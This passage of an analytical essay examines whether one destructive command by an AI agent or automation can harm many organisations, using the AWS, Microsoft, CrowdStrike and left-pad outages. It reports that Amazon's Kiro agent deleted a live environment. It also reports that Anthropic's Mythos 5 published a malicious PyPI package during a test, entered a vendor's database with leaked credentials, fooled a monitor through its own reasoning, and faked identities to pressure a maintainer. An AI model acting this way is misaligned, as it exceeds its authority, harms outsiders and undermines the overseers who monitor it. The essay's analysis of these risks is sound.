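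Selective reporting biases the evidence in two directions. Few people report a mistake they reversed within seconds, so reported incidents look worse than mistakes in general. Kumar and colleagues note that cases where controls worked are seldom made public. But large companies, where a bad command could affect the most people, can handle failures internally and have good reasons not to disclose them. Al Hasan and Biswas expect their sample to under-represent such cases.

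Kumar and colleagues count each event as one record no matter how many victims it had, so an outage at a thousand companies would add as much to their totals as a lost folder. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

Some reports are also wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 that the underlying sources contradicted. One of the 2 concerned the lost season of *The Challenge*. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) attributed the loss to an AI agent, but the broadcaster blamed human error.

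Drug safety has a similar difficulty, because doctors and patients report only some side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommends a simple rule based on the number of patients studied. By the same rule, a few hundred incidents can rule out little.

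### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. A cautious observer who has seen nothing can ask how large p could be and still leave the record clean one time in twenty. That means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that after n trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is roughly 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove there is none, and that one should ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

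Cassandra's 432 trials produced no permanent losses, which gives an upper bound of 3/432, or 0.7%, on the rate of permanent loss. But the trials were not really independent. Four models each attempted 36 differently worded tasks three times, and repeat runs nearly always ended the same way. Treating the 36 tasks as the true sample raises the bound to 3/36, or about 8%.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they rebuilt reported incidents offline and tested current models on them. In 51 of the 108 reconstructions, nothing went wrong in the main runs, but the failure rate could still have been as high as 20% for those run 15 times and 11% for those run 30 times. They later reproduced the reported harm in 39 of the 51. They used older or weaker models in 23 cases and corrected the reconstruction in the other 16, for example by allowing more time or adding a missing detail of the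 product. Some of the clean results therefore reflected real improvement in the models, while others came from tests that couldn't have caught the problem.

Even if none of Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 incidents spread to many organisations, the upper bound on the share of mistakes that do would be 3/547, or about one in 180. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million incidents without a single case of spread. If one mistake in a million does spread widely, a collection of 547 has only about one chance in 1,800 of containing an example. These figures are shares of reported mistakes. They can't be converted into shares of all tool calls, because nobody knows how many calls went well.

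Rare events can still account for much of the total harm. If one of a million mistakes costs $10 billion and the others cost $10,000 each, the true average is about $20,000, and that one mistake causes half of all the damage. Anyone who examined 547 of the mistakes would almost certainly miss it and find an average of $10,000.

A good reply is that a failure that stopped thousands of companies could not go unreported the way a lost folder can. *Missing data as data* points out that finding no cases is much stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. For very large failures, the sample is every destructive mistake that agents have made. Nobody has counted those, but if there have been a million and none spread that far, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at three in a million. The public might still not learn that an agent had caused an outage, since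 the company involved would have to disclose it. Even so, the lack of known cases is better evidence for the objection than any of the incident collections.

A record in which no mistake has spread limits only the estimate of average risk across all the agents that have made mistakes so far, and most of the known ones were working on a developer's files or a small company's database. Suppose only one mistake in 100,000 comes from an agent with access to a system that thousands of organisations depend on, and half of those mistakes spread. There would still be about a 60% chance that none of the first 100,000 mistakes spread, even though any mistake by an agent with that access would have a 50% chance of spreading. If companies then gave ten times as many agents such access, the overall risk would rise tenfold, with no sign of the increase in the earlier record.

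## Errors inside a cloud provider's control systems

Thousands of organisations can depend on one cloud provider's systems. The provider's engineers and automated programs hold credentials for these shared systems, while a customer such as PocketOS holds credentials for its own account. At Amazon, a person mistyped a command in 2017, two automated processes interfered with each other in October 2025, and an AI agent reportedly deleted part of a live service that December. At Microsoft in November 2026, ordinary automation spread a software fault to most of the servers in front of the company's email service.

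### Why one command reaches so many customers

The control plane is the part of a computing service that configures and directs the rest. It starts and stops servers, assigns requests to them, and supplies the addresses programs use to reach each other. The data plane is the part that does the customers' own work. Suppose a bakery chain runs its website on a rented server. If the control plane fails, the pages keep loading, but the chain can't add a second server for the Christmas rush or replace the first one if it breaks.

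A cloud provider's customers share its control systems. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions, and a command to a region's control plane can affect every customer there. This is fan-out, because all those customers depend on the same service. The command touches only the provider's own property, so the premises about credentials and ownership both hold, but thousands of other organisations can still lose service.

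But some shared systems also take part in every request, and when one of those fails, work in progress stops too.

### A mistyped command in 2017

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for websites and apps. On February 28, 2017, the S3 team was investigating in the Northern Virginia region why the S3 billing system was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017), an authorized team member followed an established procedure and ran a command to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed a larger set.

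The extra servers supported two subsystems:

- **The index** keeps track of where every file in the region is. S3 cannot fetch, list, store or delete anything without it.
- **The placement subsystem** finds space for new files, and it needs a working index to do so.

The index and placement subsystems both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. The mistaken command ran at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time. S3 could fetch, list and delete files again by 12:26 p.m., though the index did not fully recover until 1:18 p.m. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command ran.

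The restart took longer than AWS expected because the company had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in the meantime. Engineers also had to check that the index was intact. Those checks lengthened the outage, but an index that pointed to the wrong data would have been worse.

Other Amazon services in the region relied on S3, so customers could not start new rented servers or load some disks from saved copies. CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* describes trouble at thousands of websites and apps. For two hours AWS couldn't update its status page properly, because the editing tool also relied on S3. The company reported no lost data.

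### Limits on removing capacity

AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs 800. An engineer means to remove 10 but types 400. The removal tool is set not to go below 800, so it stops after removing 200 and the subsystem keeps working. If the tool removes five servers a minute, removing those 200 takes 40 minutes, which gives somebody time to notice the mistake and cancel the command.

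Neither limit depends on the judgement of whoever sends the command. They would restrain an AI agent as firmly as they restrain an engineer, provided the agent had to use the tool and could not change its settings. The premise about redundancy refers to this kind of check, although AWS added these limits only after the outage.

Limits of this kind are measured in servers, so they can miss destructive calls that change very little but disable a great deal. In October 2025, for example, the fault was in a single address record.

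### An empty address record in October 2025

DynamoDB is an Amazon database service. Outside customers use it, and many of Amazon's own services use it to keep track of their work. To connect, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request.

These machines change constantly, so AWS updates the record automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. Late on October 19, two of them collided:

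1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started applying it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked up one of these, applied it quickly to every address, and began its routine deletion of old plans.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
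4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use. Every machine's address disappeared from the record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, and a person had to repair it by hand. Ordinary automation had carried out the whole sequence, and each program had permission for its actions. The collision was possible only because the system ran more than one Enactor, which it did for redundancy.

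Engineers identified the faulty record within 50 minutes and restored it at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the outage began. Most of the disruption came afterwards, as the failure spread through services that depended on DynamoDB or on each other. All times in the table are Pacific.

| What failed | Began | Recovered | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | The address record was empty |
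| Starting new rented servers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | The software that manages Amazon's physical machines needs DynamoDB |
| Network settings for new servers | 5:28 a.m. | 10:36 a.m. | A backlog had built up while servers could not start |
| Load balancers, which share traffic among servers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | Health checks failed on new servers that had no network settings yet |
| Calls through Amazon's call-centre service | 7:04 a.m. | 1:20 p.m. | It relied on the load balancers and other impaired services |

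The trouble with new servers continued after DynamoDB recovered because of the way AWS manages its physical machines. The management software holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each machine and renews it every few minutes. It could not renew the leases without DynamoDB, so they gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually got the system working again by holding back new work and restarting parts of the software.

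The load balancers then made the problem worse. They run automatic health checks to test whether each machine is responding, and stop sending traffic to machines that fail. New servers with no network settings failed these checks, passed them later and failed again. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which began taking whole groups of working machines out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal.

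Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout, as expected when a failure is mainly in the control plane. Many customers still lost service because their programs needed DynamoDB or another Amazon service that depended on it. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. The outage also affected some customers in other regions, who could not run queries in Redshift, an Amazon data-analysis service, because a defect made some of its sign-ins depend on Northern Virginia.

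The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, and some Redshift systems stayed down until early on October 21. As in 2017, AWS reported no permanent loss of customers' data. Copies of databases in other regions caught up once the record was restored, and AWS promised to fill in delayed call-centre reports by October 28. Insurance Age's *CyberCube estimates $38m to $581m insurance loss from AWS outage* reports an early estimate of insured losses by CyberCube, a cyber-risk modelling firm, which thought the lower end of the range more likely.

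AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also announced a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. AWS had applied the same principle to its S3 tool in 2017 and promised to audit its other operational tools for similar checks, but eight years later its load balancers still lacked this one.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

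Two months later, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an outage at AWS. Amazon uses Kiro internally and sells it to customers. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers let Kiro change a system used by customers in mid-December 2025. The agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

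Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI, because someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of access permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It did not deny that Kiro was involved. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

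Both accounts can be true, because the agent decided to delete a live environment and the role allowed it. An engineer with the same role could have sent the same command, but Amazon gave no reason to think that an engineer would have. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which addresses judgement as well as permissions because a second person can object to a bad plan.

#### Which service and region failed

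Only AWS Cost Explorer failed, a tool that shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's services. The Financial Times headline wrongly suggests that AWS as a whole failed. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the event had interrupted a single cost-management service, "not AWS generally". Amazon said that computing, storage, databases and its hundreds of other services kept working, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

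In its blog post, Amazon said only that the failure was in one of its 39 regions. In a statement to The Register, quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the company narrowed this to one of its two regions in mainland China, Beijing and Ningxia. AWS's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China (Ningxia)* (2020) announced that Ningxia would run Cost Explorer for both regions, and the company's current guide for China, *Billing and payment*, lists only a Ningxia address for programs that use it. The failure was therefore probably in Ningxia, although Amazon has not named the region.

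Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's phrase "one of 39 regions" understates the outage's reach, because the Cost Explorer reporting tool went down for all of AWS's mainland China business. If so, customers in Beijing lost the tool too. Even then, the outage affected only one reporting tool in one country.

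The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon responded to another Financial Times report, about failures of its shopping site. According to Quinn, Amazon admitted that AI tools played a role in only one of these failures, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from outdated documentation. The engineer took the action, so this was not a destructive action by an agent.

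The public evidence on Kiro remains thin, consisting of anonymous accounts and AWS's defense of a product it sells. AWS's public list of post-event summaries has no entry for the incident. The engineers' instructions to Kiro, the exact permissions it had and the reason the rebuild took 13 hours are unknown. Neither AWS nor the anonymous sources reported any permanent loss of data.

The damage stayed small mainly because the agent deleted Cost Explorer, which customers use to understand their bills but other services don't need in order to run. DynamoDB's address record was far smaller, but its loss disrupted much of a region. An agent with permission to change that record could have done similar harm with an equally poor decision. Nothing published suggests that Kiro had such permission. Still, a badly configured role let it delete a live service at the world's largest cloud provider, which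 began requiring a second person's approval only afterwards.

### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook for businesses, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. This was the largest of the four failures, and it did not begin with a deletion.

Exchange Online sits behind a gateway, a large group of servers that receive incoming connections and pass them on. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, who traced the failure to a fix that the company had prepared for these servers in July. The fix contained a defect called lock contention. A software lock lets only one task at a time use a resource, and under heavy load too many tasks were waiting for the same lock. Servers with more processor cores run more tasks at once, so the newest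 machines were the most vulnerable, but Microsoft had tested mainly on older ones. Microsoft had released the fix gradually over several weeks, as good practice recommends, and saw no trouble for more than three months.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says three conditions together exposed the defect: some servers were out of service, traffic from the meeting and chat program Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination would normally have been harmless. Moving the Teams traffic was a routine use of redundancy, since the company keeps two gateways so that services can switch between them. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that an automated system made the switch about 15 hours before the outage.

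Servers then began to freeze. Microsoft's first explanation, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026), was that servers were failing their health checks and dropping out of service, which put more load on the rest. Automation moved their traffic to servers that still worked, and those froze in turn. If a fraction f of the servers is out and the others share the work equally, each one carries

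1 / (1 − f)

times its normal load. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already missing that day, which by itself meant about 16% more work for each remaining server. With half the servers out, the load doubles. With 80% out, it is five times the normal level. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding in less than two hours.

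Restarting the servers did not work at first for the same reason. A restarted machine returned to a group that was still mostly out of service, so it received several times its usual load plus the backlog of requests, and it froze again. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change couldn't quickly undo one from months earlier, so engineers wrote a new update. They took servers out of service in groups, restarted them, installed the update and restarted them again before gradually letting traffic back in.

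Two safeguards that should have contained the failure did not. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), an analysis of the insurance questions by the law firm Bracewell, notes that the partitions between groups of servers did not hold and that Exchange Online, unlike Teams and SharePoint, could not switch to the other gateway. Microsoft now plans to use smaller failure zones and to respond differently when Teams traffic has to move, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026).

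There is no evidence that an AI agent caused this failure. Microsoft said on November 13 that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved, and El Cronista reports that the final review also ruled out AI tools. Early speculation about AI was natural in a month with several large technology failures, including a stoppage of US flights.

#### The cost of a lost day

Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. Undelivered email waited in queues, and the company extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. The main outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and left a backlog, so the extension may have prevented some messages from being returned to their senders.

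Estimates of the cost of the lost time vary widely. Infobae reports a preliminary estimate from Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses, somewhat below the range for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. According to Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365*, CyberCube expects less than $100 million, with a cautious ceiling of $350 million, while Kovrr, another company that prices cyber risk, had suggested as much as $700 million.

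Insured losses are only part of the total. According to Infobae, some policies cover only malicious attacks, and others pay nothing for the first four hours of an outage, or the first 12 or more for large companies. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites an estimate of about $7 billion in total losses from the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. That is seven times the legal threshold for catastrophe, used here only as a measure of size. Spread over the service's roughly 430 million users, it comes to about $16 each, less than an hour's pay for most office workers in rich countries. This makes the estimate believable, but much of the work may have been postponed rather than lost.

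Some of the harm is harder to measure in money. IBTimes Australia reports that British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Hospitals can usually reschedule a cancelled operation, but the patient may get worse while waiting.

### Redundancy and the loss of data

For service interruptions, the 2017 outage clearly contradicts the premise that no single command is enough. AWS had designed S3 to lose significant capacity with little effect on customers, but one wrong input still stopped it across a region.

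In two of the later cases, the redundancy caused harm. Amazon's extra Enactor emptied the address record, and Microsoft's automation, meant to keep the service running, passed an overload from one server to the next.

The premise holds up better for permanent loss. These failures affected thousands of organisations, and in Microsoft's case probably most of its business email customers, yet the companies reported no destroyed customer data. People mostly lost time. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, by contrast, a much smaller error came close to erasing years of records.

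The safeguards do not deserve all the credit for this. The 2017 command removed servers, the 2025 clean-up deleted a list of addresses, and Microsoft's defect froze machines that only passed connections along. None of these actions was aimed at stored data, so they did not test whether a provider's systems would refuse a valid command to erase the files of every customer in a region. Providers may well have stronger protections against that, such as separate copies and delayed deletion, but these outages are weak evidence for them.

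## A package uploaded to a public software registry

Amazon and Microsoft decide who may send commands to the systems their customers share. Public software registries also serve thousands of organisations, but anyone can open an account and publish a package. In 2026 an AI agent published a malicious package on a registry during a security exercise, and strangers' computers installed it.

### How registries distribute code

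Developers build most programs partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs such as reading a date or drawing a chart. A registry is an online catalogue of packages. The main one for the Python programming language is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and the main one for JavaScript is npm. *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (Holterhoff, 2026) describes both as catalogues where anyone can publish, the first person to claim a name gets it, and users must judge for themselves what to trust.

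Suppose the bakery chain's website needs a calendar. Its developer adds a calendar package to the site's list of dependencies, and an installer program downloads it. The calendar package depends on perhaps ten other packages, and each of those may depend on more. The installer downloads them all, so the bakery can be running code written by hundreds of people its developer has never heard of.

Usually nobody watches a package being installed. Many companies have a server that rebuilds their program and reinstalls its packages whenever a developer changes the code. The program's list of dependencies often allows a range of versions, such as 2.3 or anything later in the 2 series, so that fixes arrive automatically. Some packages also run code during installation.

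Publishing a new version can therefore put code on many computers within minutes, even though the publisher has no credentials for any of them. The premise about credentials is still literally true, because a registry account controls only its owner's packages. The code spreads when other people's computers install those packages.

### A security exercise on the real internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such exercise with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic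 and Irregular, which built the exercise.

The agent published a malicious package on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed and ran the package. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for harmful code. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials during the installation, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database.

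Nobody had authorised an attack on outsiders, but Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the agent could look for the flag. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that the agent did not know the vendor existed and had not chosen it as a target. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Neither report mentions deleted data in this incident. The vendor can replace the leaked credentials, though this won't reverse the access the agent already had to its database.

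Anthropic found the incident in July 2026, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic has not said when the upload happened.

### Recklessness and biased reasoning

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the agents had been wrong about where they were. By September it had changed its mind. It now attributes the agent's behaviour to recklessness, meaning a readiness to pursue a task even when that could do harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

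The evidence for bias is fairly strong. Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result the agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly said so at about 1% of its actions during the run. When the vendors' scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

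The evidence for recklessness comes from replaying parts of the run with changes. Just before the agent committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned the upload to the real PyPI only when the researchers stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead in 22% of replays.

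A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. This matters for ordinary agents too, because people usually give instructions at the start of a long job.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incident. One monitor, which reviews an agent's work afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says other safeguards, which it turns off for these exercises but includes in its released products, would have blocked the attack. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

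To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates cover more than uploads, because severe harm included deceiving a person or faking an identity as well as publishing a malicious package. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

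The improvement over Mythos 5 is real, but that model was an outlier. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older, took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs. A better sign of progress comes from a related test, which measures how often a model uses credentials or files outside its sandbox when most of the tasks can't be solved any other way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

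### Whether the upload was a single destructive call

The run consisted of 1,881 actions over at least ten hours. The agent settled on its plan at about action 67 and published the package at about action 1,400. Nearly everything in between was preparation, and code reached a stranger's computer only through the upload. The agent then had to take further deliberate steps to enter the vendor's database.

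One call reached 15 outside systems, although the agent published three versions of the package. The call was not destructive, because the code stole secrets but damaged nothing. If the agent had instead uploaded code that erased files, the same call would have been destructive, with fan-out.

This case is poor evidence about ordinary mistakes, since the agent was trying to attack somebody and kept at it for hours. But it spent those hours getting ready to publish, and an agent that maintains a package for its owner may already have permission to do that. Such an agent could release a bad version with one call, without intending any harm.

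### The removal of left-pad in March 2016

In 2016, a human programmer showed how large an effect one routine call to a registry could have. Azer Koçulu, who lived in California, was in a dispute with the messaging company Kik over which of them could use the package name "kik". npm, the company that ran the registry, sided with Kik. On March 22, Koçulu responded by running a command that removed all 273 packages he had published.

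One of them was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Few people had heard of it, but thousands of projects depended on it, often through several other packages. They included Babel, a tool that much of the industry used to prepare JavaScript for browsers. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began to have hundreds of failures a minute as installers around the world tried to download a package that no longer existed.

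The registry's rules at the time allowed Koçulu to remove the packages. The damage spread through dependencies, since a project failed if any package it depended on failed. Programs already running kept their copies of the packages and were unaffected, but developers could not build or install new programs that needed them.

Another developer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but it was version 1.0.0, and some affected projects relied on a package that accepted only version 0.0.3. npm restored the original from a backup by 4:55 p.m., two and a half hours after the trouble began. People lost working time, and BTW Media points out that nobody has established how many builds failed.

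npm later stopped people from removing a package more than 24 hours old if another project depended on it. Like AWS's minimum capacity for S3, this limit applies whoever sends the command.

### New packages and established ones

The two cases differ mainly in whether anyone already depended on the package. A new package reaches only those who choose to install it, and at first hardly anyone does. The Mythos 5 package apparently reached nobody except scanners, which install whatever is uploaded. An established package already has other software depending on it. People had downloaded left-pad more than 15 million times before its removal.

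Established packages are harder for an outsider to change. In a separate test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the attempt failed. A new package on PyPI needed no such approval, and a new version from somebody who already has publishing rights doesn't need it either.

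Harm can spread quickly from a public software registry. SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise* describes an attack in which people used stolen credentials to spread malicious code to more than 400 npm packages in under four hours, starting with well-established ones. The code was built to copy itself from package to package. An ordinary faulty release would stay in one package but still reach everyone who installed that package.

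### A faulty release with millions of dependents

A rough estimate of the reach of a bad version is

installations per hour × share that accept the newest version × hours before withdrawal

A hypothetical package with 100 million installations a week is installed about 600,000 times an hour. If a fifth of those installations accept the newest version and the registry withdraws it after two hours, about 240,000 installations receive it. The number of organisations affected is much smaller, because one company's servers may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

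To reach the billion-dollar level, those installations would have to cause an average of about $4,200 in damage each. A version that only failed to work would probably cause much less, since most developers would lose an hour or two, as they did with left-pad. A version that deleted files would cause more damage. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a common npm package, deliberately released versions that reportedly overwrote files with heart emojis on computers in Russia and Belarus. Companies can easily replace a build server, but a developer's laptop may hold unsaved work, and either may hold credentials for live systems.

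A version that runs but gives slightly wrong answers could do the most damage. It might pass the tests, go into finished products and corrupt records for weeks before anyone noticed. None of the registry cases here followed this pattern, so any estimate of its likelihood is a guess.

**Pinned versions** keep most bad releases out. A project can record the exact version of every package it uses, and its installer then ignores newer versions until somebody updates the record. The project decides when to update, unlike when a vendor pushes updates to machines without asking their owners. However, pinned projects also miss security fixes, and they depend on the old version staying available, which is why the replacement for left-pad did not help everyone.

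**Release delays** block a new version until it has been public for some days. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that a developer named Woodruff estimates this would cut exposure to attacks by 80 to 90%. Critics object that if everybody waits, nobody will find the problem during the wait. Woodruff replies that security vendors and registries look for attacks without waiting for users to suffer them. The Mythos 5 incident supports that reply, because only scanners are known to have installed the package and PyPI removed it within the hour. But scanners look for code that resembles an attack, which an honest error in a calculation does not, so people may have to use the new version before anyone finds the error.

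Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, and it can hold or block suspicious ones, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically delays a package by about five minutes, which is enough time for an automated check but not for a person to review every release.

Withdrawing the package quickly prevents further installations but does not remove the copies people already have. Companies that have built the faulty version into a finished product must find it, rebuild the product and send the repair to their own customers.

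## A faulty update sent to 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers had no way to delay it. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the update and distributed it through the company's usual release system, with no AI agent involved. The company was entitled to send it because customers had installed its software to receive such updates.

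### A mismatch that the checks missed

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can track everything that happens on the machine. An error there can crash the whole computer, while one in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new kinds of attack. It does this several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Attackers had found ways to misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to each other, and the July 19 rules were meant to detect this misuse.

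CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version from February. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while every rule accepted any value in the 21st field. On July 19, one of two new rules required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached invalid memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

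Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

- The software that builds the sensor did not compare the number of fields with the number of values.
- All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- The validator, a program that checks each file of rules before release, used the definition with 21 fields and passed the file.
- The sensor did not check that a value existed before trying to read it.

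CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March but did not run each new rule on a working sensor. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on the March test, the validator and the success of four earlier rules of the same type.

The mismatch caused no small failures before the outage, which counts against the premise that bad judgement shows up in them first. Each successful release gave CrowdStrike more reason to trust its checks. An AI agent with permission to release rules would have received the same passing results.

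Shareholders later alleged, citing former employees, that CrowdStrike had no quality assurance team. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed their fraud suit in January 2026. The suit never reached a trial on how well the company had tested its updates.

### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the computers

The update went live at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected, but the others had already saved the faulty file to disk.

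When an affected computer restarted, CrowdStrike's Falcon software often read the faulty file again and crashed Windows before the computer could download the corrected version. Falcon loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave separate repair steps for computers that could not stay online long enough to get the correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains that someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file.

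Some computers recovered after several restarts, and cloud providers could automate part of the repair on rented servers. But someone had to repair many of the computers in offices, at check-in desks and in hospitals in person. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

CrowdStrike could send the file to another million computers with almost no extra work, but repairing that many took a great deal of work. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million computers by hand would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person.

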